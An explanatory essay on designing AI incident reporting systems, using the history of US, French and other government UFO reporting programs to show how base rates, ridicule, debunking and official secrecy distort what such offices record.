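# Designing AI incident reporting: what government UFO programs and other reporting systems show about noise, ridicule and secrecy

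## How reports of unusual events are sorted, and how sorting fails

An incident reporting system lets people who notice that something went wrong, or nearly did, tell an organization that can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have relied on such systems for decades. In AI incident reporting, users, employees, companies and journalists describe events in which an AI system contributed to harm or crossed a limit that someone had set for it, and an office or database collects the descriptions so that people can learn from them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found that most policy definitions of an incident, including the one in the EU's AI Act, count only harm that actually happened. Others also include near misses, which are events that could foreseeably have caused harm but did not. The survey also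 found no standard scheme for categorizing incidents, which makes it hard to compare how different organizations triage reports, that is, how they decide how urgently and thoroughly to examine each one.

Governments have been sorting reports of unidentified flying objects (UFOs) for much longer than reports about AI. Military and civilian offices have collected them since 1947, and US officials now call the objects unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). Most of the reports had ordinary causes, many could never be settled, some involved military secrets, and ridicule discouraged the most credible witnesses, including pilots, from coming forward. An office that receives AI reports can expect similar problems, and the UFO offices left extensive records of how they handled them. The comparison is limited because the harms of AI systems are often obvious and documented, whereas no government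 has publicly confirmed an exotic cause for a UFO, so nobody can count how many real cases the offices missed. AI systems also tend to produce logs, though the company that holds them may be the one accused.

### The path of a report

An airline pilot sees a light at night that flares far brighter than the stars around it and fades within a minute. Someone has to notice an event before it can be reported, and whether they do depends on who is looking and with what equipment. The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which has handled such reports for the Pentagon since 2022, acknowledged in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* that it tends to receive more reports from places with more US military sensors. Software detects many AI incidents, but not all of them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which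 people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The pilot then decides what the light was. A pilot who decides it was another aircraft has nothing to report, and neither does a patient who receives bad advice but never learns that an AI system produced it. The next step is filing a report, which takes time, a channel the pilot knows about, and some willingness to look foolish. Fliegerfaust's *When another pilot makes a joke* recounts a radio exchange in Rhode Island in which a private pilot described a small silver canister hovering near the aircraft, and another crew wished the pilot good luck with the aliens.

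Once a report arrives, someone screens it. GEIPAN, the UAP office of the French space agency, receives about 1,000 requests a year, according to *A classification methodology consolidated over decades*, its account of its own methods. Staff answer more than half of them at once or send the person elsewhere, and around 200 lead to an investigation. Investigators compare the account with known phenomena, and would probably find a match in the pilot's case. During the year to May 2025, AARO received 42 reports of objects in space from civilian pilots. Using three-dimensional models and reports from several kinds of source, its analysts attributed every one to sunlight glinting off a satellite. When two reports describe the same event, the office merges them to avoid counting it twice.

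The last steps are to close the case, reply to the pilot and publish the result. GEIPAN's procedure includes informing the witness, and it removes names before publishing. The first of its seven stages is receiving testimony, so its files contain no record of cases lost earlier, when people notice an event, decide what caused it and choose whether to report it.

### Three ways to close a case

Investigators can close a case as resolved (they found a cause), as insufficient data (they had too little evidence to judge) or as unexplained (they had good evidence and still found no cause). GEIPAN separates the last two by scoring each case on how strange it remains after comparison with known phenomena and on how much reliable information supports it. The stranger the case, the better the information must be before GEIPAN will call it unexplained. It classes a strange case with little reliable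 information as insufficient data.

The French figures show why cases that lack data need to be counted separately from both solved and unexplained ones. CNES, the space agency, classes 24.6% of cases as clearly identified, 39.7% as probably identified, 32.4% as unidentified for lack of data and 3.3% as unidentified after investigation. Adding the last two figures would support the true but badly misleading claim that France cannot identify more than a third of its UFOs. The opposite mistake is as easy to make with the Pentagon's figures. Of the 319 reports in its fiscal 2025 count, AARO resolved 114, archived 191 for lack of data and selected nine for further analysis by specialists. Treating the archived cases as harmless, and therefore resolved, would raise the resolution rate from 36% to 96%.

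Cases with insufficient data can also change category later, which is a reason to keep them. In the same period AARO resolved 256 cases from earlier years, and its analysts used a new modeling tool to identify 238 reports, old and new, as satellite flares.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

Screeners can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report they pursue that describes nothing real and important, and a miss is a report they dismiss that does. How often each occurs depends on the screeners' skill and on the base rate, the share of all incoming reports that describe something real and important. A report of a foreign drone over a naval base would count toward that share, but a report of the planet Venus would not.

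Suppose 1,000 reports arrive and 10 are real. The screener is good, and passes 90% of the real reports and only 10% of the rest. Nine real reports go through to the investigators, along with 99 of the 990 others. Of the 108 reports on the investigators' desks, 9 are real, or 8.3%, and one real report has gone into the bin. In general, if *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of real reports that pass and *f* the share of other reports that pass, then the share of passed reports that are real is

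*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, however careful the screener is. Investigators who find nothing eleven times out of twelve may wrongly conclude that the screener is incompetent or the reporters are fools.

The same arithmetic applies to lie detectors. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a US National Research Council committee imagined giving a polygraph test more accurate than any in field use to 10,000 employees of security agencies, 10 of them spies. Between 95% and 99.5% of those who failed would be innocent of spying, depending on the example. The committee also found that, with a single test, 81% of those flagged would be guilty among criminal suspects with an even chance of guilt, but only 0.4% would be deceptive among employees of whom 1 in 1,000 was deceptive. The base rate mattered far more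 than either the accuracy of the test or the threshold for failing it. Changing the threshold to catch more spies also means accusing more innocent people.

The screener's 90% may not hold steady in practice either. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, and misses rose from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from clutter about as well as before, but they were more likely to answer that nothing was there. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices. Telling people after each image whether they had been right made them even more likely to answer that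 nothing was there, presumably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that answer. The average effect may be overstated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects, and searching an image is not the same task as reading a report. Still, an analyst who has just closed several hundred cases as balloons is getting much the same feedback. If the screener in the example missed 30% of real reports, three of the ten would be lost instead of one.

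### What ridicule does to the numbers

The base rate describes only the reports that arrive, so it can fall even when real events are just as common. Stigma, the harm a person expects to their standing or career from making a report, can cause this. Suppose 20 people each witness a different real event. If such reports are tolerated, 10 of the witnesses file, and their reports arrive among 990 others. If such reports are mocked, only 2 file, but the other 990 reports still arrive. The table gives average results for the same screener as before.

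| | 10 of 20 witnesses file | 2 of 20 witnesses file |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Real reports passed | 9 | 1.8 |
| Other reports passed | 99 | 99 |
| Real share of passed reports | 8.3% | 1.8% |
| Real events lost, out of 20 | 11 | 18.2 |

Investigators in the tolerant office chase 11 empty reports for every real one, while those in the mocking office chase 55. Ridicule has lowered the share of real reports, so an official in the mocking office has stronger statistical grounds than before for dismissing the next report out of hand. Bringing witnesses back would raise both the share and the number of real reports. If all 20 filed, 15.4% of the passed reports would be real, and investigators would have 18 real events to study. The tolerant office could also reach 15.4% by halving the share of empty reports its screener passes, but it would still have only nine real events.

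This argument depends on ridicule deterring real witnesses more than mistaken ones. If it deterred everyone equally, the office would receive fewer reports but the base rate would not change. There is reason to think that people with a reputation to protect are easier to deter, and the best historical case is meteorites. *Science and Social Intelligence about Anomalies*, a 1978 study by the sociologist Ron Westrum, traces how eighteenth-century scientists came to accept that stones fall from the sky. The French Academy of Sciences formally rejected three such stones in 1772. When the German physicist Ernst Chladni argued for meteorites in 1794, he was attacked so strongly that he would not publish the names of physicists who agreed with him, for fear of harming them. Meteorites were generally accepted only after 1803.

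Some of the doubters had relied on a lack of reports. In 1759 John Pringle, later president of the Royal Society, reasoned that if meteors really reached the ground, strong evidence would have turned up long ago. The Society's own journal had already printed an account of one striking the earth in Jamaica. In the part of the study titled *Savants and Social Intelligence*, Westrum called Pringle's assumption the fallacy of complete reporting. Ridicule had kept some accounts out of print, and their scarcity was then taken as evidence that nothing had fallen. Westrum did not think the scientists foolish, because the assumption would have been sound for less outlandish events, which they would probably have heard about. The meteorite story shows that an absence of reports is weak evidence wherever people have something to lose by reporting. It does not support any particular claim that is ridiculed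 today, though UFO advocates are fond of it.

Modern figures on how much goes unreported are poor. The independent panel that studied UAP for NASA (2023) wrote that stigma "almost certainly leads to data attrition" but gave no amount. *Unpacking the Pentagon's Latest UAP Release*, a 2026 article in the magazine Flying, notes that the former Navy pilot Ryan Graves told Congress in 2023 that 95% of pilots' sightings go unreported. That number is an estimate, and Graves campaigns for better reporting channels. *Learning From Pilots At the Oshkosh Air Show*, by Enigma Labs, a company that collects sightings, describes an informal survey in which 45% of pilots said they had seen UAP and only 10% of those had reported it. Pilots who stop to talk to such a company are unlikely to be a random sample. Both figures are closer to the mocking office than to the tolerant one, though neither measures how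 many of the unreported sightings would have mattered.

Counts of AI incidents can be misread in the same way. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count reflects how willing people are to report, how widely AI is used, and how often each use causes harm. A year with few reports might mean that systems were safer or that employees had learned not to report problems.

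### Doubt, explanation and debunking

Officials don't have to believe what a witness says. Doubting a claim means withholding belief until the evidence is good enough, which competent screeners do routinely. Finding an ordinary cause goes further, because the investigator has to show what the witness actually saw. Debunking instead aims to reduce interest in reports by publicly explaining them away, and it can succeed even if some of the explanations are wrong.

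All three appear in *Report of Meetings of the Office of Scientific Intelligence Scientific Advisory Panel* (Durant, 1953). It records the discussions of five scientists, led by the physicist H. P. Robertson, whom the CIA asked in January 1953 to review the UFO evidence. The panel was doubtful and insisted that anyone who claimed a new phenomenon must document it convincingly. It also found ordinary causes. Radiation counters at Los Alamos had given odd readings during a series of observations, and Luis Alvarez, a physicist on the panel, used the circuit diagrams and records to trace the readings to the instruments. The panel also proposed a public education program for "training and debunking". Training would teach people to recognize balloons, meteors and mirages. Debunking would use television, films and popular articles about solved cases to make the public less interested in flying saucers.

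The panel wanted fewer reports because it feared that a flood of them would clog the channels needed to warn of an attack. The Air Force had received 1,900 reports in 1952, most with little usable data, and the panel judged that following up every case would not be worthwhile. A campaign to make the subject less respectable would reduce the number of poor reports, but it included no protection for a radar operator or pilot who had seen something important. Durant recorded the panel's own warning that if UFOs became discredited in a reaction to the scare, the country would be less able to detect hostile activity. The panel still expected its program to run for at least a year and a half.

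## The US Air Force's UFO investigations, 1947 to 1969

The US Air Force had been collecting UFO reports for five years when the Robertson Panel met to advise on the program in January 1953, and it continued until the end of 1969. It explained most of the reports correctly. Yet by the time it stopped, many Americans distrusted its explanations, and so did some of the scientists who had worked on them. One cause was the pressure on its staff to explain reports away. The other was secrecy, because officials who knew what had caused some sightings told the public something else.

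### Sign, Grudge and Blue Book

On June 24, 1947, private pilot Kenneth Arnold reported nine disk-shaped objects flying near Mount Rainier, in Washington State, at more than 1,000 miles per hour. Newspapers covered the story, and hundreds of similar reports followed. At first no military office was responsible for assessing them. According to *Investigation of UFOs*, an article from the CIA's journal, officers variously blamed new aircraft, natural events, misread ordinary objects and spaceships before the Air Force Chief of Staff ordered a single project to assess the reports, on December 30, 1947.

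That project, Sign, began work in January 1948 at Wright Field in Dayton, Ohio. Its staff feared at first that the objects were Soviet weapons. The CIA historian Gerald Haines writes in *CIA's Role in the Study of UFOs, 1947-90* (1997) that they eventually attributed almost all sightings to hysteria and hallucination, hoaxes, or misidentified familiar objects, but did not rule out an extraterrestrial cause. According to Edward Ruppelt, who later ran the Air Force's investigations, the staff had argued in a draft estimate in 1948 that the saucers were extraterrestrial, and General Hoyt Vandenberg rejected it for lack of physical proof.

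Project Grudge replaced Sign and set out to calm the public. Its staff explained sightings as balloons, planets, meteors, reflections and "large hailstones", but could not explain 23% of the reports they studied. They recommended shrinking the project because, as Haines summarizes it, the Air Force's interest encouraged people to believe in UFOs. The Air Force announced the end of Grudge in December 1949, though a remnant continued until 1951.

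Several generals were unhappy with this work, and in March 1952 the Air Force started again with Project Blue Book, under Captain Ruppelt. He had more than ten staff, an officer at each air base to forward reports, and authority to interview military witnesses without going through the chain of command. He simplified reporting, partly to reduce ridicule of witnesses, and commissioned a standard questionnaire from the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor in Ohio. He also removed three people from the project for being too committed to one theory or another. This sensible design lasted about a year.

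Blue Book inherited its predecessors' files, so the totals usually given for it go back to 1947. The National Archives' *Project BLUE BOOK* reprints an Air Force fact sheet with a total of 12,618 reports, 701 of them unidentified. The Air Force's yearly totals add up to those numbers.

| Years | Reports | Unidentified | Share unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1951 | 843 | 90 | 10.7% |
| 1952 | 1,501 | 303 | 20.2% |
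| 1953–1954 | 996 | 88 | 8.8% |
| 1955–1969 | 9,278 | 220 | 2.4% |
| All years | 12,618 | 701 | 5.6% |

More than two fifths of the unidentified cases date from 1952. From 1955 onward, the share of reports left unidentified was about an eighth of the 1952 share. Either the investigators had become much better at finding causes, or they had become more willing to record one.

### What "unidentified" meant

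According to the National Archives' *Aliens at the Archives* (2017), the Air Force sorted reports as identified, insufficient data or unidentified, much as GEIPAN later did. A report counted as "insufficient data" if it lacked, for example, the time or duration of the sighting or the object's position in the sky.

The fact sheet gives only the total and the 701, leaving out the middle group. Major Hector Quintanilla, then head of Blue Book, told the AP (1967) that of 1,060 reports submitted in 1966, 30 were unexplained and another 424 had insufficient data. Blue Book had therefore identified about 57% of the reports. Counting those with insufficient data as identified would raise the figure to about 97%.

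*Project Blue Book Special Report No. 14* (1955) sorted the early reports more carefully. For the Air Technical Intelligence Center, Battelle analysts coded about 3,200 reports for machine processing. Two analysts could agree on an identification, but all four had to agree to call a case unknown. They still classed about 22% of the reports as unknown and 9% as having insufficient information. They also rated each report's quality, and unknowns made up about a third of the best reports but less than a fifth of the worst. If unknown cases were only badly described ordinary ones, their share should have fallen as quality rose.

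That result counts against the idea that better data would have explained every report. It is weaker evidence for anything exotic, because the people who rated the reports also judged their causes, and trained military observers, who tended to supply the better reports, may have been more likely to see unusual aircraft. The analysts tried to build a consistent picture of a "flying saucer" from the unknowns but could not. They thought it highly improbable that any of the objects were beyond the technology of the day.

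### The Robertson Panel

UFO reports became a national security problem in July 1952, when radar operators at Washington National Airport and Andrews Air Force Base tracked unexplained blips over the capital and interceptors found nothing. The Air Force suggested that the cause was temperature inversions, layers of warm air that bend radar beams. Civil aviation investigators later confirmed that inversions often produced such blips. The CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, put the chance that UFOs threatened the country at one in 10,000, which he thought was still too high to ignore, and his agency assembled the panel.

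Robertson, who worked at the California Institute of Technology, chaired the panel. The other members were Luis Alvarez, an expert on radar; Samuel Goudsmit, a nuclear physicist; Thornton Page, an astronomer; and Lloyd Berkner, a geophysicist who arrived only on the third afternoon. J. Allen Hynek, the Ohio State University astronomer who advised Blue Book, attended as an associate member. Haines writes that the panel studied the subject for 12 hours. But Durant's minutes, which make up most of the CIA's *Report of Scientific Advisory Panel on Unidentified Flying Objects* (1953), record about 20 hours of meetings between January 14 and noon on January 17, plus a last afternoon of unstated length. That time includes some drafting.

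The Air Force supplied 75 case histories that it considered its best documented. The panel discussed eight cases in detail and about 15 more briefly, out of about 2,300 in the files. It spent longest on a color film of bright objects over Tremonton, Utah. Navy photo analysts had spent about 1,000 hours on the film and concluded that the objects gave off their own light and could not be birds, balloons or aircraft. The panel objected that the Navy team had measured brightness from a copy instead of the original film, had not corrected all its plots for camera shake, and had no data on how brightly birds reflect sunlight. After watching a film of seagulls in bright sun, the panel decided that the Tremonton objects were probably birds.

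This was good criticism, but it left the identification unproved. The panel listed tests that might settle the matter, such as filming balloons near the site in similar weather and consulting ornithologists, but gave its opinion without them. It was similarly confident about cases it had not studied. It concluded that reasonable explanations fitted most sightings and that others "might be explained in a similar manner" if more data became available. That may well have been true, but unexplained cases could not have disproved it, because the panel could always attribute them to missing data.

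### The case for discouraging reports, and its weak point

The panel's worry about air defense was reasonable. In 1953 the United States relied on radar and human observers to detect Soviet bombers, and a warning was useful only if someone could act on it within minutes. CIA analysts had pointed out the previous summer that a dozen official sightings might be open at any moment. If bombers arrived then, nobody could immediately tell them from the other sightings. Explaining every sighting was impractical, since the Tremonton film had taken months of skilled labor. The panel also saw a danger that "continued false alarms" from harmless lights would lead staff to ignore a real attack.

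Robertson had a further reason to think the reports worthless as intelligence. During the Second World War he had seen the Allies investigate Germany's V-1 and V-2 weapons before Germany used them, and by June 1944 investigators had wreckage from Sweden. Five years of saucer reports had produced no wreckage. If public excitement was generating poor reports while the number of enemy aircraft stayed the same, reducing the excitement would raise the share of reports worth a controller's time. The panel therefore urged security agencies to "strip the Unidentified Flying Objects of the special status they have been given".

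This works only if the campaign discourages poor reports more than good ones. Training could do that, because a radar operator who has learned to recognize interference stops reporting it but still reports everything else. Publicity that makes the whole subject look foolish also discourages the operator who has seen a real anomaly, a danger the panel itself had pointed out.

The panel had other options. Page wanted reports screened better near their source. Brigadier General William Garland, who oversaw Blue Book, told the panel that the Air Force should declassify as many reports as possible, send more trained officers to follow up sightings, and enlarge the staff. A separate channel for public sightings would have dealt with the congestion directly.

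Later report counts don't justify the campaign either. Reports fell from 1,501 in 1952 to 509 in 1953, but the panel had expected them to rise again that summer, and the drop came too soon to credit to a program that the panel thought would take at least a year and a half. Reports passed 1,000 in 1957 and averaged nearly 980 a year from 1965 to 1967. There is also some doubt about how open the inquiry was, because Page later recalled Robertson telling the members in a private session that their job was to reduce public concern and show that conventional reasoning could explain the reports.

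### Rules that rewarded an explanation

The panel had thought its program would need more investigators. But when Ruppelt returned from a temporary posting a few months later, he had two subordinates, down from more than ten. The Air Force gave cases with possible intelligence value to another unit, the 4602nd Air Intelligence Service Squadron, and left Blue Book with the rest.

Air Force Regulation 200-2 also restricted what base officers could tell the press. They could discuss a sighting once the Air Force had found an ordinary cause, but until then they could say only that analysts were working on it. A joint regulation of December 1953 made it a crime for military personnel to discuss classified UFO reports with unauthorized people, punishable by prison or a fine of up to $10,000. Pilots who had seen something strange now had to consider the law as well as ridicule, and nobody knows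 how many kept quiet.

The disclosure rule also made every unsolved case look like something withheld, because the public heard details only of solved ones. The Air Force told Blue Book to keep unsolved cases to a minimum. Staff could do this honestly, but critics later described how those under Captain George Gregory, who took over in 1956, changed "possible" identifications to "probable" ones and "probable" ones to certainties. A case first filed as a possible comet would then appear in the annual statistics as a comet. Haines gives the share of unexplained sightings as 5.9% in 1955 and 4% in 1956, while the Air Force's final totals give lower figures of 4.4% and 2.1%.

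When the U.S. Air Force replaced the regulation in 1966, it said it aimed to find out whether UFOs were a threat and to use any scientific or technical data in the reports. On the same page, it told officers that most UFOs had turned out to be familiar objects. This was true, but an officer who read it before taking a statement would already expect the sighting to be of a familiar object.

### Hynek and the swamp gas

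Hynek had advised the Air Force since Project Sign and had been a dependable skeptic for most of that time. In March 1966, dozens of people around Dexter and Hillsdale, Michigan, including police officers and college students, reported lights over marshy ground. The Air Force sent Hynek, who had a few days to find an answer amid a press frenzy. At a news conference in Detroit, he suggested that some of the lights could have been marsh gas, which comes from rotting plants and can glow when it ignites. He offered this explanation only for the main Michigan sightings and said he could not prove it.

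Newspapers left out Hynek's caveats. "Swamp gas" became a national joke about both Hynek and the witnesses, who felt that the government had called them fools. Gerald Ford, then a Michigan congressman, called for hearings. The explanation may have been correct for some of the lights. It failed more because an Air Force office already known for quick answers had given another one, to people who couldn't check it, than because it was wrong.

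The House Armed Services Committee's *Unidentified Flying Objects* (1966) records the hearing that followed on April 5. Harold Brown, the Secretary of the Air Force, told the committee that most sightings had simple explanations and that the Air Force would keep an open mind. A committee of outside scientists under Brian O'Brien had recently advised the Air Force to have university scientists study selected sightings and to print their reports in full. It also recommended deleting from Blue Book's publications anything that might suggest that the Air Force was withholding information. According to a memo in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Committee to Review Project Bluebook*, Brown ordered the Air Force to accept the O'Brien committee's recommendations on the day of the hearing.

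Over these years, Hynek continued to think that most reports had ordinary causes, but he came to believe that a minority fit no explanation he knew and that Blue Book had never investigated them properly. In his 1972 book *The UFO Experience*, he criticized Blue Book's methods and tiny staff, and the next year he founded a private center to study UFOs. His change of mind deprived the Air Force of its most experienced scientific defender, though it proves nothing about the sightings.

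### The Condon study

In October 1966 the University of Colorado accepted $325,000 from the Air Force for an 18-month study. Edward Condon, a physicist and former head of the National Bureau of Standards, agreed to direct it. He called himself an agnostic on UFOs. Three months later he told an audience that he was inclined to think there was nothing in the subject, but was not supposed to reach a conclusion for another year.

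A memo by Robert Low, the university administrator who became the project's coordinator, did more damage. Writing to colleagues in August 1966 about whether to take the contract, Low suggested that the "trick" would be to make the study look completely objective to the public while letting scientists see that its staff had almost no expectation of finding a saucer. Members of the project found the memo in 1967, and it reached outside critics. Condon dismissed two of the scientists involved, David Saunders and Norman Levine, and *Look* magazine published the story in May 1968. Low had been trying to win over colleagues who feared for the university's reputation, and Condon denied having known of the memo, but neither point did much to reassure people who already suspected that the Air Force had paid for a predetermined conclusion.

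Condon's staff did real investigations, and some of their cases remained unexplained. Critics usually put the share at around 30%. In one case, from August 1956, radar operators and ground observers at air bases in eastern England reported fast-moving objects. The study's analyst thought the obvious ordinary explanations were all unlikely. Another case concerned two photographs of a disk that a farmer took near McMinnville, Oregon, in 1950. The astronomer William Hartmann examined them for the study and found the evidence consistent with the farmer's account, though skeptics later argued from the shadows that the farmer had given the wrong time of day.

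In *Conclusions and Recommendations*, which opens the volume, Condon wrote that 21 years of UFO study had added nothing to scientific knowledge and that more extensive study was probably not justified. The physicist Peter Sturrock objected in *An Analysis of the Condon Report on the Colorado UFO Project* that this was one man's judgment. Condon wrote the conclusions and the summary alone, and his staff did not sign them as a common position. His conclusions are still compatible with the unexplained cases, because he was asking whether science had gained anything from UFO reports. A puzzling radar track from 1956, with no surviving instruments to check, may teach scientists nothing. But many newspaper readers took him to mean that his staff had explained every case.

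A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the scope, methods and findings of the Colorado team's study. It agreed that UFO research did not deserve high priority and called visits by extraterrestrials the least likely explanation. The panel's approval supports the study's reasoning, but the panel did not reinvestigate the cases. On December 17, 1969, Robert Seamans, the new Secretary of the Air Force, announced the end of Blue Book.

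### Spy planes and false explanations

The Air Force had hired the University of Colorado largely to answer the charge that the government was hiding things. The CIA then helped with the study on condition that nobody mentioned its role. Its photo analysts briefed Condon's group and debunked pictures of a supposed UFO from Zanesville, Ohio, to Condon's satisfaction. Haines notes that the final report did not mention the agency's part.

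In August 1955 the CIA began testing the U-2, a secret spy plane that flew at 60,000 feet when most airliners flew between 10,000 and 20,000. The first U-2s were silver, and around sunrise and sunset they reflected light from a sun that people below could not see. They looked like fiery objects far higher than any known airplane, and pilots and air traffic controllers reported them. Blue Book investigators who knew of the flights checked with the U-2 staff in Washington to see which sightings matched, and many did. The investigators then told the public that these sightings had natural causes, such as ice crystals or temperature inversions.

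The Air Force had a strong reason to lie, because an honest answer would have told the Soviet Union that the United States had an aircraft able to fly above its defenses. But the false answers also made the true ones harder to trust. Temperature inversions did explain radar blips like those over Washington in 1952, but after 1955 the Air Force also used them to explain sightings of secret aircraft. Anyone reading the files later would need flight records to know which inversions had existed. Witnesses who knew the sky well, as many pilots did, could tell that the answer was wrong but couldn't find out why.

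The number of sightings caused by the spy planes is much less certain. Haines reports that CIA officials who had worked on the U-2 and on OXCART, the faster plane that followed it in the 1960s, attributed more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s to reconnaissance flights. News stories have repeated this figure ever since, but it is based on the officials' later estimates, and Haines does not list UFO reports matched to specific flights.

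The Air Force's totals make the estimate hard to accept. The Air Force received 8,063 reports from 1957 to 1969, so spy planes over the United States would have to have caused more than 4,000 of them. Bruce Maccabee, a physicist and UFO researcher, argued that the number of reports should then have jumped when the flights began. It rose only slightly, from 487 in 1954 to 545 in 1955 and 670 in 1956. The jump in 1957 came mostly late in the year, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Reports from other causes might have declined just as the U-2 arrived and hidden its effect, but nobody has shown that they did. A high-flying plane glinting at dusk also does not resemble the low, hovering lights in many reports. Maccabee believed that some UFOs were truly anomalous, which gave him a motive to attribute few reports to spy planes, while former U-2 officials had some motive to attribute many.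 Without the flight logs, the evidence doesn't support an estimate much more precise than "many." The deception is much better established, because the CIA's own historian described it in the agency's journal.

Some of the lies protected very little. In 1955 two elderly sisters in Chicago, Mildred and Marie Maier, told a magazine about a strange code recorded from the radio. CIA officers collected the recording, and analysts found that it was Morse code from an American radio station. Leon Davidson, a chemical engineer who suspected the CIA of creating the saucer scare, asked who had analyzed it. The CIA wanted to hide that the man who had visited the sisters worked for it, so the Air Force wrote to Davidson that the man was an Air Force officer. A CIA officer then visited Davidson in an Air Force uniform. Davidson finally learned by telephone that someone had destroyed the tape and the notes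 to save space. The analysts had correctly found an ordinary explanation, but the effort to hide the CIA's role had become a real cover-up and looked like one.

The CIA also forbade any mention that it had sponsored the Robertson Panel and, after Ruppelt revealed the panel's existence in 1956, released a version of the report with references to the CIA removed. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist, read the Durant minutes at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in June 1966. When he returned to copy them, the Air Force refused him access because they were classified, and he became a prominent critic of official secrecy. A lawsuit led the CIA to release about 800 pages of UFO files in 1978. The files showed that the agency had taken little interest in UFOs after 1953, but the press reported them as evidence of secret government concern, and the agency's director, Stansfield Turner, had to ask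 his senior officers whether the agency was "in UFOs."

### Stories planted by the military

Officials had explained away sightings of the secret U-2, but later the military sometimes encouraged people to believe in saucers. The Wall Street Journal's *The Pentagon Disinformation That Fueled America's UFO Mythology* (2025) drew on interviews with two dozen current and former officials, scientists and contractors, and on thousands of pages of documents. It reported that in the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave doctored photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada, who hung them on the wall. The military preferred that local people who saw an odd aircraft talk about aliens. The retired colonel told Pentagon investigators in 2023 that his mission had been to hide the development of stealth fighters such as the F-117.

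The deception also reached inside the Air Force. For decades, some new commanders of its most secret programs received a picture of a saucer-like craft during their induction and were told they were joining Yankee Blue, an effort to copy its technology. This was a hoax, perhaps a form of hazing or a test of loyalty. An official told the director of national intelligence that it had involved "hundreds and hundreds of people". They had signed nondisclosure agreements, as many employees of AI companies do, so they could not easily ask anyone whether the story was true. Some still believed it decades later and were afraid when they described it to investigators. An office that takes testimony from insiders would find these people credible, and they would be sincerely repeating a false story.

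One explanation in the article is weaker than the others. Robert Salas was on duty underground in Montana in 1967 when guards reported a glowing object at the gate and his ten nuclear missiles shut down. Pentagon investigators concluded that the Air Force had been testing, without telling the crew, a generator that imitated the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. But the documents that the newspaper reproduced to illustrate such equipment date from 1973 and 1978, and Salas rejects the explanation. He says that the Air Force never briefed his crew on what had happened, which is consistent with the investigators' account.

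The Pentagon's 2024 historical report, which found no evidence of a cover-up of alien technology, left out the planted photographs and the hoax. The newspaper reported that the Pentagon omitted them to protect secrets and avoid embarrassment, and that the Air Force pressed for some of the omissions. Sue Gough, a Pentagon spokeswoman, confirmed that investigators had found fake program materials about extraterrestrials. She said that the inquiry was unfinished in 2024 and that a second volume, expected later in 2025, would cover "potential pranks and inauthentic materials". On November 18, 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand told Laslo that she was still waiting for it (*AARO public UFO reporting tool “should go live soon”*, 2026).

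### What the Air Force got right and what it lost

The Air Force's main judgment, that most sightings had ordinary causes, has held up. Every official review reached the same conclusion, and Hynek still believed it after he turned against Blue Book. When the Air Force closed the project, it said that no report had indicated a threat to national security, and nothing in the public record contradicts this. A program looking for Soviet weapons could reasonably stop after finding none in 22 years.

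The Air Force found it harder to keep the public's trust. In a Gallup poll in 1973, four years after Blue Book closed, 57% of Americans who had heard of UFOs thought they were real. Official secrecy was not the only cause, since films and magazines also had a lot to do with it. But the secrecy gave people who distrusted the government a true example to cite. It also meant the Air Force could not clear itself by publishing its files, because some of the explanations in them were false.

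Data quality also suffered. A scientist who wanted to study the unexplained cases would first have to work out which explanations of the other cases to believe. For cases with insufficient data, it was often too late to collect what was missing, because the small staff had not followed up while witnesses still remembered the details.

Witnesses could also report to private UFO groups, which had been taking reports since the 1950s. After 1969, the Air Force advised callers to contact such groups, or the police if they felt in danger. Many of the records, including Hynek's personal files, ended up in private hands. Vincent (2026), in *Pentagon seeks access to vast private UFO records collection*, reports that the Pentagon's current UAP office, which must review this history for Congress, plans to pay a nonprofit in New Mexico for access to its archive. A defense official said the archive held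 hundreds of thousands of unique case files. The official was justifying a contract without competing bids, so the number may be too high, but even a tenth of it would exceed Blue Book's entire collection.

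## France's public UFO office and Britain's closed one

In 1977, eight years after the US Air Force stopped collecting UFO reports, France's space agency, CNES, created a study group called GEPAN to collect them in France. In a 1979 brochure, GEPAN explained that reports had multiplied since the Second World War and that more and more researchers had taken an interest. According to CNES's *GEIPAN*, a short history of the office, the agency replaced GEPAN in 1988 with SEPRA, which also monitored orbital debris, and replaced SEPRA with GEIPAN in 2005.

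GEIPAN has no security role, and it tells people who fear for their safety to call the police. Unlike the air defense network the Robertson Panel worried about, it does not have to warn anyone of an attack, so its staff can spend weeks on a case.

### How GEIPAN takes a report

Anyone who has seen something strange in the sky can report it to GEIPAN, although minors need a parent's permission. The office does not investigate secondhand accounts. Witnesses can report through its website or make a statement to the gendarmerie, the military force that polices rural France. The gendarmerie and civil aviation authorities forward reports to GEIPAN, so an account can reach the office even if the witness has never heard of it.

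France's UFO office had only three full-time employees, plus more than 20 trained volunteers around the country, according to the *Report of the Sky Canada Project* (2025), in which Canada's Office of the Chief Science Advisor compared several countries' systems. Investigators visit the site in about a tenth of cases. An investigation can take 250 hours, though few take that long.

Before GEIPAN declares a case unexplained, an investigator always meets the witness for a cognitive interview, a method psychologists developed for questioning witnesses to crimes. The witness mentally returns to the scene and describes everything freely before the interviewer asks about details. GEIPAN admits that some cases may remain unexplained because the interviewer asked a closed or badly timed question, or showed too little empathy, and so missed the detail that would have solved the case. This gives the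 office a practical reason to treat witnesses well, whatever it thinks of their accounts. GEIPAN puts hoaxes at under 1% of cases but won't reveal how it detects them, so outsiders can't check that figure.

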